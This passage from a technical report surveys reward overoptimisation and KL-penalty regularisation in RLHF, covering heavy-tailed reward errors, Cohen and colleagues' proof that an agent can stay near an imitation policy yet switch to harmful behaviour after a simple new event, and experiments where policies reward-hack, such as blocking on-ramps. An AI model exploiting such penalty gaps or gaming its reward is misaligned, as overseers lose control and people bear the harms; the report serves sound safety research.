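The independence assumption is hard to relax. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet selecting strongly for a high proxy reward yields outputs almost entirely with true rewards between −1 and 1, because only those can have large errors. The true reward therefore stops growing as selection strengthens. Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0. By this report's calculation the limit is 1, because within that range a higher true reward still makes a very high proxy reward more likely.

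Optimising a measure can also be worse than useless when its error depends on the true goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and studies a case in which large errors occur mainly where the true goal is low. In that case, optimising the measure drives the goal to zero while the error goes to infinity.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will produce them. In the example above, a training run that sampled a billion outputs from the reference policy would have about a one in a thousand chance of getting even one with an error of a million. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an unrestricted run would drive both the proxy reward and the KL divergence to infinity, and possibly the true reward as well.

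The concern is greater for runs that cap the divergence or adjust λ to hold it near a target. The hypothetical AI can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits reward errors, and how extreme those errors are. Once the proxy reward is very high, making the errors more extreme is the most effective way to raise it further, and the AI can stay within the cap by letting the quality of its ordinary responses fall.

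Kwa and colleagues find the same problem when they model optimisation without KL, as choosing at random among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a heavy enough tail, raising the threshold again leaves the average true reward where it started. An independent error with a light enough tail lets the average rise without limit.

### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

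Strictly speaking, a language model with a limited context window has finitely many possible outputs, so its reward errors have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed. This means the error term never exceeds the largest error, but if that error is enormous, the guarantee is worthless in practice. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether the errors look heavy-tailed over the range that optimisation can reach.

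Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, each 1,024 tokens long, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards were approximately normal for the Pythia model on random text and for Starling on Llama's text. The result for Starling on random text was ambiguous. They give more weight to the result on Llama's text, because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than one that picks tokens at random.

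Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-reward sequences with an algorithm designed to find adversarial inputs. The best sequence they found had a reward of only 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. In the heavy-tailed example, by contrast, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats raised average reward by 1,000.

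This is good evidence about two fairly small models, but the experiments measured rewards, not errors. Still, a light-tailed reward with a heavy-tailed error would be unusual, because the true reward would have to cancel the error's extremes. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. According to the paper, future sources of reward could be heavier-tailed, since heavy tails are common in real-world quantities such as financial returns.

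The theorem rules out overoptimisation when reward errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on the true reward, since a response that triggers a large error may also have features that people dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open models measured. If dependence is the explanation, light tails alone do not rule out overoptimisation.

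One remedy is to bound the reward so that the proxy can't assign extreme values. But this creates a new error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would stop accounting for huge gains and losses if its designers clipped its profits.

Another remedy is to change the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with a Rényi divergence. This family of measures includes KL as a limiting case, and its higher orders penalise large values of π/π0 more heavily. In the example above, moving a probability of 0.001 onto the extreme outputs raises KL by 0.02 nats but raises the Rényi divergence of order 2 by 13.8 nats. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the rise in proxy reward when the chance of a value above x falls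 at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy-tailed distributions, but not the x^−2 tail, which is heavier still.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on proxy rewards raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, with the sign preserved. This keeps the ranking of responses but gives extreme scores far more influence. They then scored the model with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. Under a KL penalty, this score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it mostly rose and levelled off. Every penalty had a weight of 1, and Rényi divergences of these orders are never smaller than KL, so part of the stability may have come from a stronger penalty.

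### Adversaries based on knowledge of the reward

Even with light-tailed errors, the limit on the imagined adversary's changes depends only on λ and π0, not on how reliable the reward model is. Suppose two reward models assign the same scores, but one learned from a million human comparisons and the other from a hundred. With the same λ and π0, the KL penalty hedges against the same changes for both. If the designers then discover that the reward model overrates emoji answers, the robust set stays the same unless they change the proxy, λ or π0.

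Other methods start by specifying how the reward might be wrong. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the true reward has a known correlation ρ with the proxy over the behaviour of the reference policy. The adversary may choose any reward function with that correlation and a fixed mean and variance. Solving the adversary's problem exactly gives a penalty based on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there.

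The strength of this penalty relative to the proxy is √(1−ρ²)/ρ, which is 0.48 when ρ = 0.9 and 1.73 when ρ = 0.5, so trusting the proxy less makes the penalty stronger. Their objective is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the reference policy if the assumption about ρ is correct and the trained policy does only things the reference policy might also do.

The assumed positive correlation ρ between the proxy and true rewards can easily be wrong. In the chatbot example, the proxy ranks emoji answers above plain ones and the true reward ranks them below, so the correlation is −1 and any positive ρ is wrong. The method also requires a finite variance, which an error with an x^−2 tail does not have.

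*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a different set: a region of plausible reward functions around the fitted reward model. Under the worst reward function in this region, a response's score drops by an amount that depends on how unusual its internal features are relative to those of responses from the model before reinforcement learning. The drop is largest where the reward model had the least relevant data.

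The adversary in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* makes low rewards more likely than the designers believe and incurs a penalty of η per nat of change. If the possible rewards for a response are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the adjusted reward is μ − σ²/(2η).

Although this adjustment resembles the error term for normal errors, σ²/(2λ), it varies from one response to another, so it steers the policy away from responses whose reward is uncertain. The error term is the same for all responses and therefore lowers the guarantee without changing which policy is best. Suppose the designers are certain about the reward of 1 for plain answers but attach a standard deviation of 2 to the reward of 2 for emoji answers. With η = 1, the adjusted rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy at λ = 1 then answers plainly 96% of the time and has a true reward of 0.96, compared with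 0.77 from the KL penalty alone and 0.90 for the reference policy. The example is favourable because the designers' uncertainty happens to match the actual error.

The paper sets η equal to λ "for simplicity". Under this default, a designer who halves λ to let the policy move further from the reference also doubles the deduction for uncertainty. Separate coefficients would let the designer adjust the two kinds of caution independently.

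An explicit adversary also needs a good measure of uncertainty, but an ordinary reward model outputs only a single score. One option is to train several reward models and use their disagreement as the measure. With five models, however, the typical relative error in the estimated variance is about 71%, by the paper's estimate. The models can also share mistakes. If all five overrate emoji answers by the same amount, they do not disagree, so σ is zero and the adversary makes no deduction.

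## Proofs that a penalty can be exploited, and what each claim predicts

The limits in the previous section come from errors in the reward, and they remain even when the penalty measures exactly what its designers intended. Cohen and colleagues study an error in the penalty itself. Nobody can write a formula for how trusted people act, so the reference policy is an imitation, a model that learns to predict what those people would do. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can stay close to the imitation while doing things the people would never do.

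### Close to the imitation but far from the people

Let τ be the trusted policy, π0 the imitation and π the agent's policy. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule for ordinary distances that two towns each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart.

Cohen and colleagues show this with coins, in a version of the 1% example from the first section. The coin τ never lands heads, while π0 and π both land heads 1% of the time. As before, KL(π‖π0) is zero and KL(π‖τ) is infinite. Yet KL(τ‖π0) is only log(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats, so π0 looks like an accurate imitation of τ. Making heads rarer in π0 and π brings KL(τ‖π0) as close to zero as one likes, but KL(π‖τ) stays infinite.

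KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Training a model to predict people's actions makes KL(τ‖π0) small, so the imitation seldom gives a low probability to something people often do, but it may still give too high a probability to something they never do. The penalty limits KL(π‖π0), but designers care about KL(π‖τ), which can be large even when KL(τ‖π0) and KL(π‖π0) are both small.

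An optimiser can also make an action much more common than it is in the imitation. Suppose people take some harmful action once in a billion opportunities and the imitation gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the people's policy, but only 4.6 nats from the imitation.

### Why near-optimal reward can be cheap

The coin example shows that a bad imitation can leave a gap, and the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that even an extremely good one does. Their imitation uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could be producing the data. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more. Programs that predict badly lose weight as data arrive.

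In the theorem, trusted people choose the first actions in a long history and the agent chooses the rest. At some point an event E happens for the first time. The theorem states that there is then a policy, π*, whose expected reward is as close to the maximum as one likes, and whose KL divergence from the imitation over the rest of the agent's life is below a fixed limit. The limit depends on Δ, the number of bits needed to describe E, the reward function and a target level of reward, plus a small constant. The proof has four steps:

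1. Write a program for π*. It searches through policies until it finds one whose expected reward exceeds the target.
2. For every program in the imitation's collection, write a twin that behaves like the original until E happens and then follows π*. The twin needs at most Δ extra bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Until E happens, each twin makes the same predictions as its original. No amount of data from that period can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights does not change.
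4. When E happens, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and all of them predict π*. The imitation therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π* gives it. This means that log(π*/π0) is never more than Δ · log 2, and neither is its average, the KL divergence.

The limit is therefore 0.69Δ nats. The published theorem divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a limit about twice as large when the KL divergence is in nats.

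Suppose Δ is 20 bits. The twins then have about a millionth of the weight, and the KL divergence is at most 13.9 nats, however many actions the agent takes. Realistic descriptions would be much longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

Nearly all of this penalty comes at the start. Suppose π* always picks one of two actions, and that all the other programs assign the two equal probability at every step. The first 20 actions add 13.2 nats to the penalty. Because those actions all fit π*, the imitation then gives π* a weight of about one half. After 30 actions that weight is 99.9%, and all the actions after the first 20 add only 0.7 nats in total. Cohen and colleagues saw a similar initial penalty in their experiment on a language model, which a later section describes.

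A one-off penalty is a weak deterrent when the reward keeps accumulating. If π* gets an extra 0.01 reward per step and λ = 1, the extra reward offsets the penalty of 13.9 after about 1,390 steps.

Cohen and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that near-optimal reward is harmful in their setting. It could be harmful, for example, because the only way to secure near-maximal reward permanently is to stop people from controlling the reward. The theorem also doesn't show that a real training algorithm would find π*. But if an optimiser finds the best policy within a KL limit of 0.69Δ or more, that policy must earn at least as much as π*.

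### More data and other distances

To exploit this loophole, an agent can imitate π0 until a new event occurs that is simple to describe, and then switch to another policy. The KL divergence over a lifetime is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, and imitating π0 adds nothing to that sum, so waiting uses up none of the permitted divergence.

More training data helps very little. The number of actions the people took affects the limit only because the simplest events may already have happened. Cohen and colleagues compare this with naming the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month, and then doing the same for the second month of your life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

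That event could be too far in the future for a particular agent to reach. But the arrival of a given time step is always a new event, and step numbers have short descriptions. A standard code uses about 40 bits for any number near a billion and about 50 for any number near a trillion. By this calculation, a thousand times more experience raises the limit by only 7 or 8 nats.

Changing the measure of distance can make the problem worse. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximises reward within a limit on this distance, only reward-optimal actions become more likely than under the reference policy. If any other action became more likely, the agent could move a little of that action's probability to an optimal action, raising the expected reward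 without increasing the distance.

This holds even if the reference is the trusted policy itself. Suppose people never take some harmful action, but it has the highest reward. With a total variation limit of 0.05, the best policy takes it 5% of the time, because total variation measures only how much probability is moved. Any finite limit on the KL divergence from people's policy rules the action out entirely. Cohen and colleagues therefore keep the KL penalty and look for a better reference policy.

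### An imitator that asks for help

They propose using the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which was designed for a different purpose. The imitator keeps a set of the most credible models of the demonstrator, the person or policy it is learning from. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the more credible models. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in the set gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

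If the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. In the coin example, if the set contains τ, the imitator gives heads a probability of zero, so no policy with a finite penalty can produce heads.

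Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the imitator with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There are about half a million possible models of the travel agent's habits, and α is 10^−14. In one case, the probability of a recommendation ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 across the credible models, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

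The proven bound on requests for help is much weaker than this result. It limits the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking. If all the models in the example start with equal weight, the limit is about 10^50. This is enough to prove that requests eventually become rare, but too large to be a useful estimate of how many there will be. A larger α would lower the bound but make the true demonstrator more likely to drop out of the set. In the example, the chance of it ever dropping out is at most about five in a billion.

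The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models considered at the start, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. To set α well, designers must estimate the true demonstrator's starting weight. Nobody knows how to approximate the method efficiently for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards an approximation, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

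*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a method of this kind that can run on ordinary models. It draws an output from one of k models, chosen at random, and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After a fixed number of rejections, it gives no answer. With s = 1, it never accepts an output to which any of the models gives zero probability. But the method relies on disagreement between the models, so it offers no protection if they all give the same harmful output too high a probability.

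Staying close to a demonstrator may also limit what an agent can achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. A designer might reward an AI for curing malaria even if the intermediate steps were unlike anything a person would try. Cohen and colleagues accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman performance.

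*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the same kind of uncertainty to make an agent cautious, without a KL penalty. The agent treats rewards as low as −L as possible, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, trying something new could raise its score only slightly but could lower it a great deal. Data cannot rule out that the first time a simple new event occurs, every reward from then on will be −L, for the same reason that data cannot separate the twins in the theorem above. When the agent's expected score falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes control.

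They prove that the optimising part of this agent is never the first to cause an event E if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where K(E) is the length of E's description in bits and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the L required. The agent is not computable, and it avoids harmful new events but also harmless ones, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor that lacks the restriction.

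### Do neural networks behave like ideal predictors?

The negative results concern Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their results. They argue that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure in this setting is a reason to worry about real systems as they become more careful and open-minded. Ebtekar and Cohen cite recent work suggesting that neural networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction.

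Evidence also shows that neural networks can behave in the opposite way. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate experts on simulated robot tasks. Each network output a normal distribution over actions. In states unlike those in the demonstrations, the network should have been uncertain, but its variance collapsed towards zero. The KL penalty then became very large. If two normal policies have the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by 1, their KL divergence is 1/(2σ²), which is 0.5 nats for σ = 1 and 5,000 nats for σ = 0.01.

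These imitators led to a very large penalty for departing from the reference in a new situation, whereas the theorem predicts a small one. The large penalty doesn't guarantee safety, because it held the agent to a confident guess that was often poor. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable. They fixed the problem with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that becomes more uncertain farther from the data. The agents learned much better, but a reference policy that is uncertain in new situations is also closer to the one in the theorem.

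The experiments used small networks and robot control, so they may not carry over to language models. But they show that the theorem's conclusion depends on how the imitation handles unfamiliar situations. The last step of the proof requires only that the imitation cont ​ain the harmful policy with some weight w. The KL divergence is then at most log(1/w) for any kind of model. The proof gives a lower limit on w for Solomonoff induction, but researchers have to find w by experiment for a neural network.

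### How the two claims fit together

The argument in this subsection is original to this report, but it starts from a published result. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the duality theorem holds for any convex penalty. They also prove that the adversary's most damaging change to an action's reward, Δr, is λ times the penalty's gradient, which is the rate at which the penalty rises as the policy takes that action more often.

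As the first section noted, the theorem can hold for a penalty with a gap. The imagined adversary then has the same gap. If the penalty hardly rises as a harmful behaviour becomes more common, its gradient is small, so the adversary takes little reward away from that behaviour.

In the earlier example, people take the harmful action once in a billion opportunities and the imitation takes it 1% of the time. If the action has a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −10, and the only alternative has a reward of 0 on both measures, the best policies with λ = 1 are as follows.

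| Reference policy | Adversary's cut to the harmful action | How often the policy takes it | Guaranteed minimum | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.60 | 99.6% | 5.40 | −9.96 |
| People | 10.00 | 0.002% | 0.00002 | −0.0002 |

Each guarantee is correct for its own robust set. The imitation gives the higher guaranteed minimum although its policy is far worse, so a designer who compared only the guarantees would choose the wrong reference.

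For any given policy, replacing the people with the imitation reduces the adversary's cut by λ · log(π0/τ), which is 16.1 here. This difference measures the gap and distinguishes it from a penalty that is merely too weak, for which the intended and computed penalties would give the same cut.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues can be translated in a similar way. Since log(π*/π0) is never more than Δ · log 2, the adversary's best move reduces the reward of π* by at most λ · Δ · log 2 along any course of action. With λ = 1 and Δ = 20, the reduction is at most 13.9, for a policy that might collect a reward in the thousands.

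The same reasoning applies to penalties that assign a fixed amount to each action. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 for every vase it breaks in view of its camera, and none for vases it breaks out of view. The adversary can then lower the reward for breaking a vase in view by up to λ, but it cannot lower the reward for breaking one out of view. The policy is therefore hedged against the designers having overrated breaking a vase only when the vase is in view.

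If the computed penalty is not convex, the equivalence fails, because taking the conjugate twice returns the highest convex curve that never rises above the penalty, not the penalty itself. The game therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty than the one in the code.

In the earlier two-action example, A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, the reference policy takes each action half the time, and λ = 1. If the code caps the KL penalty at 0.1 nats, a policy that takes A 75% of the time has a penalised objective of 0.65, but the adversary can lower its expected reward only to 0.70. The best policy now always takes A, because moving further from the reference policy doesn't increase the penalty once it reaches the cap.

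Part of the theorem still holds, since the policy earns at least its penalised score under every reward in the robust set. But that set may no longer be useful. With the sampling bug from the first section, the code computes a negative penalty for some policies. The penalty is not convex, and the robust set no longer contains the original reward used in training, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

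### What each claim predicts

The table compares predictions for a penalty the theorem covers with predictions for a penalty that has a gap. Entries in the two columns can both be true of the same training run.

| Change or measurement | Robustness claim | Exploitation claim |
|---|---|---|
| A larger λ | The robust set grows and the guaranteed minimum falls | The computed penalty falls, but the behaviour it was meant to discourage may not |
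| A stronger optimiser | The guaranteed minimum rises towards its highest possible value | The unwanted behaviour becomes more common while the computed penalty stays low |
| Exact computation of the penalty | The guarantee applies exactly | Exploitation of computation gaps stops, but exploitation of definition gaps continues |
| A changed reward | The finished policy earns at least the guaranteed minimum under any reward in the robust set | No prediction for a finished policy; retraining on a reward that does not favour the unwanted behaviour removes the main incentive to use a gap |
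| An independent measure of the penalised behaviour | No prediction | The independent measure rises while the computed penalty stays low |

A fall in true reward during training fits both claims. The theorem allows it whenever the true reward lies outside the robust set, and heavy-tailed error can cause it even with a perfect penalty. A gap can also cause it. A fall that gets worse with a stronger optimiser still fits both claims, because the optimiser could be exploiting a gap or just optimising a bad proxy better.

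If a larger λ helps, that also settles little, because a strong enough KL penalty keeps any policy near its reference even though the gap remains. In the imitation example, raising λ from 1 to 2 cuts the probability of the harmful action from 99.6% to 60%, and raising it to 5 cuts it to 7%. A failure to help is more informative. For the robot with the camera, a larger λ penalises breaking vases in view more heavily but has no direct effect on breaking them out of view. If the robot has to break one or the other, a larger λ increases the hidden damage.

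Computing the penalty exactly helps distinguish the two kinds of gap. If the bad behaviour then disappears, the optimiser was probably exploiting a computation gap. If the behaviour continues, either the penalty measures the wrong thing or λ is too small.

Changing the reward gives two further tests. The first is to score a finished policy under a reward in the robust set. Because the theorem is proven, a score below the guaranteed minimum must come from sampling noise or from code that does not compute the penalty the theorem assumes. The second is to train with every reward set to zero. The best policy under an exact KL penalty is then the reference policy, so if training moves the policy steadily away from the reference, the penalty must be rewarding that movement. This test cannot detect a badly chosen reference, because the agent would converge to it.

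The clearest way to distinguish a weak penalty from an exploited one is to measure the penalised behaviour in a way the optimiser does not train on. If the penalty is sound but too weak, the computed penalty and the independent measure should rise together. If the optimiser is exploiting a gap in the penalty, the two should diverge increasingly as optimisation continues.

The independent measure has to cover situations that the computed penalty leaves out. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which the code computes the KL penalty only on training prompts that include a safety guardrail. On such prompts, an average KL divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees that the rate of responses a judge labels unsafe changes by at most 10 percentage points. The guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary chat without the guardrail, where the same model could change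 much more. Measuring safety again on the training prompts would miss that change.

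## Experiments on whether penalties protect against a wrong reward

The duality between a penalty and an imagined adversary is a theorem, but experiments can test whether penalties protect against the mistakes in real reward functions. Such tests require a known true reward, which ordinary training runs lack. Researchers therefore choose a "true" reward themselves, hide it from the optimiser, train a policy on an imperfect substitute, and score the policy on both rewards.

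When both the true and proxy rewards are known, one can check directly whether the true reward lies in the robust set, but the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for example, shifts each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averages zero. If that policy is the reference, its average reward error is also zero. Because the exponential function is convex, the average of exp(error/λ) then exceeds 1 unless the error is zero everywhere. By this report's calculation, the true reward therefore lies outside the robust set for every λ. Subtracting a large enough constant from all the proxy rewards would bring the true reward inside the set, but would lower the guaranteed minimum by the same amount.

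A more useful test is whether the penalised policy earns more true reward than some alternative. Some studies compare it with the reference policy or a policy trained to the end without a penalty. Others compare it with an unpenalised policy that has moved equally far from the reference. These comparisons can give different results for the same penalty.

### A grid world and control tasks

Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small grid, with a reward of 5 for picking up a pill, −1 for stepping in water and 0 otherwise. They used entropy regularisation as the penalty, at several strengths, and calculated the worst-case change an adversary could make to the reward for each move. On the square to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. These changes are largest under the strongest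 penalty. The agent almost always takes the best move when the penalty is weakest.

This experiment illustrates the theorem but has no separate true reward. Suppose the pill is really worth 2 and every other reward is correct. With four possible moves and a uniform reference policy, the sum in the adversary's rule for the square beside the pill is 0.25 · exp(3/λ) + 0.75, which is above 1 for every λ. The guarantee therefore never covers this mistake, although fetching the pill may still be the right thing to do.

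Eysenbach and Levine trained agents with an entropy bonus, then tested them on simulated control tasks with altered rewards or dynamics. Success under altered dynamics would be useful to engineers, but the theorem about rewards does not imply it, and their theorem about dynamics does not imply it for an ordinary entropy bonus.

### What a KL penalty does to the true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study from OpenAI, set the pattern for later tests on language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses in place of human raters. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters were then trained on these labels. The optimiser used only the proxy's scores, and the 6-billion-parameter model's score, called the gold reward, served as the true reward.

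Without a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward closely followed the formula

gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their gold reward peaked later and higher.

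The study then varied the penalty weight, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The weight did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, as stopping the run early would. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. According to the study, these results may be sensitive to the training settings.

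The theory predicts the higher proxy reward, because the exact solution of the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence. That solution also has the highest guaranteed true reward at that divergence. But the guarantee is only a lower bound on the true reward, so it can rise while the true reward stays the same.

The runs without a KL penalty were also constrained, because their training algorithm, PPO, limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit appeared to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and the study could not explain why.

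Several later results agree. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the models exploited the weaker judge to a similar extent at every weight.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn directly from people's preferences without training a separate reward model. These methods usually include the KL penalty in their training formula, yet the curve from the OpenAI study also fitted how their quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers, varied with KL divergence. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that quality under these methods peaked after 30–40%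 of the training data and then declined as the divergence grew. The method proposed in that paper kept the divergence low, an effect the paper compares to early stopping.

One result does not fit the early-stopping account. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared weakening the penalty with resetting the reference policy to the current policy at intervals. Resetting gave better results than a weaker penalty from the start or one weakened in stages. In a summarisation test, longer intervals between resets also gave a higher gold reward for a given divergence. The paper's explanation is that the penalty keeps the policy near a region, found in the previous interval, where the reward model works well. If so, the choice of reference policy matters as well as the strength of the penalty.

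### Penalties on states instead of actions

A chatbot that answers a single prompt doesn't have to deal with the later consequences of its answer. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also studied tasks with lasting consequences, and used a known true reward in each:

- **Traffic:** The proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on commuting time. Without a penalty, the trained policy makes self-driving cars block motorway on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.
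- **Pandemic:** The proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- **Glucose:** The proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of a diabetic patient's health.
- **Tomatoes:** A robot should water tomatoes, but it gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.
- **RLHF:** A small reward model is the proxy and a large one provides the true reward.

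Laidlaw and colleagues tested two changes to the usual penalty. First, they compared the policies' occupancy, which is how often each policy reaches a state and takes a given action there, instead of their action probabilities within each state. Second, they replaced KL with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π/π0 under π, minus 1. The chi-squared divergence increases much more when a policy does things the reference rarely does. Suppose a policy gives a response 1% of the time that the reference gives once in 100,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference. The KL divergence is 0.06 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is 9.98.

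The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each type of penalty. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. For RLHF, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
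| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

All the penalties in the table prevented the large losses that occurred without one, but improving on the reference policy was harder. The usual KL penalty on actions brought no meaningful improvement in either the pandemic or the glucose task. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy did better, closing 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the glucose task, but only about a tenth of it in the pandemic task.

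In the glucose task, nearly all of the improvement came from measuring occupancy, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, which barely changes its action probabilities but over time moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In the tomato task, most of the improvement came from using chi-squared.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves under a chi-squared penalty on occupancy, given the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide such a bound in general. This is consistent with the duality theorem, which applies to penalties on actions, because a reward that correlates with the proxy may lie outside the robust set.

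These results are somewhat optimistic because the penalty weight was chosen to give the highest true reward, which Liu and colleagues point out is impossible when designers don't know the true reward. In the same environments, they compared the penalty method with their own, in which an adversary can choose any reward with a given correlation to the proxy. They chose the assumed correlation by worst-case reward rather than true reward, which gave values between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the task.

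The policies trained for the worst case earned more in that case, as expected, and had competitive true rewards. A broader test used 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlation levels. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, these policies had the highest average reward and the least variation over a wide range of levels.

One version of the method assumes that the designers know which features determine the true reward. It performed best under the worst-case reward built from the proxy's features, but performed less well when the true reward included features absent from training.

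Liu and colleagues also found a practical weakness in the earlier experiments. The neural network that estimates the occupancy penalty had received too few training updates, so some policies visited states that the reference policy never visits, where the penalty should have been extremely large. Training the network for longer greatly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case reward without any change to the formula.

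### Cautious reward models

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, asked whether a more cautious reward model could make the KL penalty unnecessary. They trained an ordinary reward model on people's preferences between summaries, then fine-tuned it to be pessimistic. For each text, a language model wrote 64 summaries, and they selected the one the reward model scored highest. Fine-tuning lowered the scores of these selected summaries relative to those of the reference policy's summaries, while training the reward model to keep predicting the human preferences accurately. An overrated summary therefore loses its high score unless the preference data support that score.

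They trained policies on both reward models, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model then judged the resulting summaries against summaries written by people. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's summaries won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
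| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

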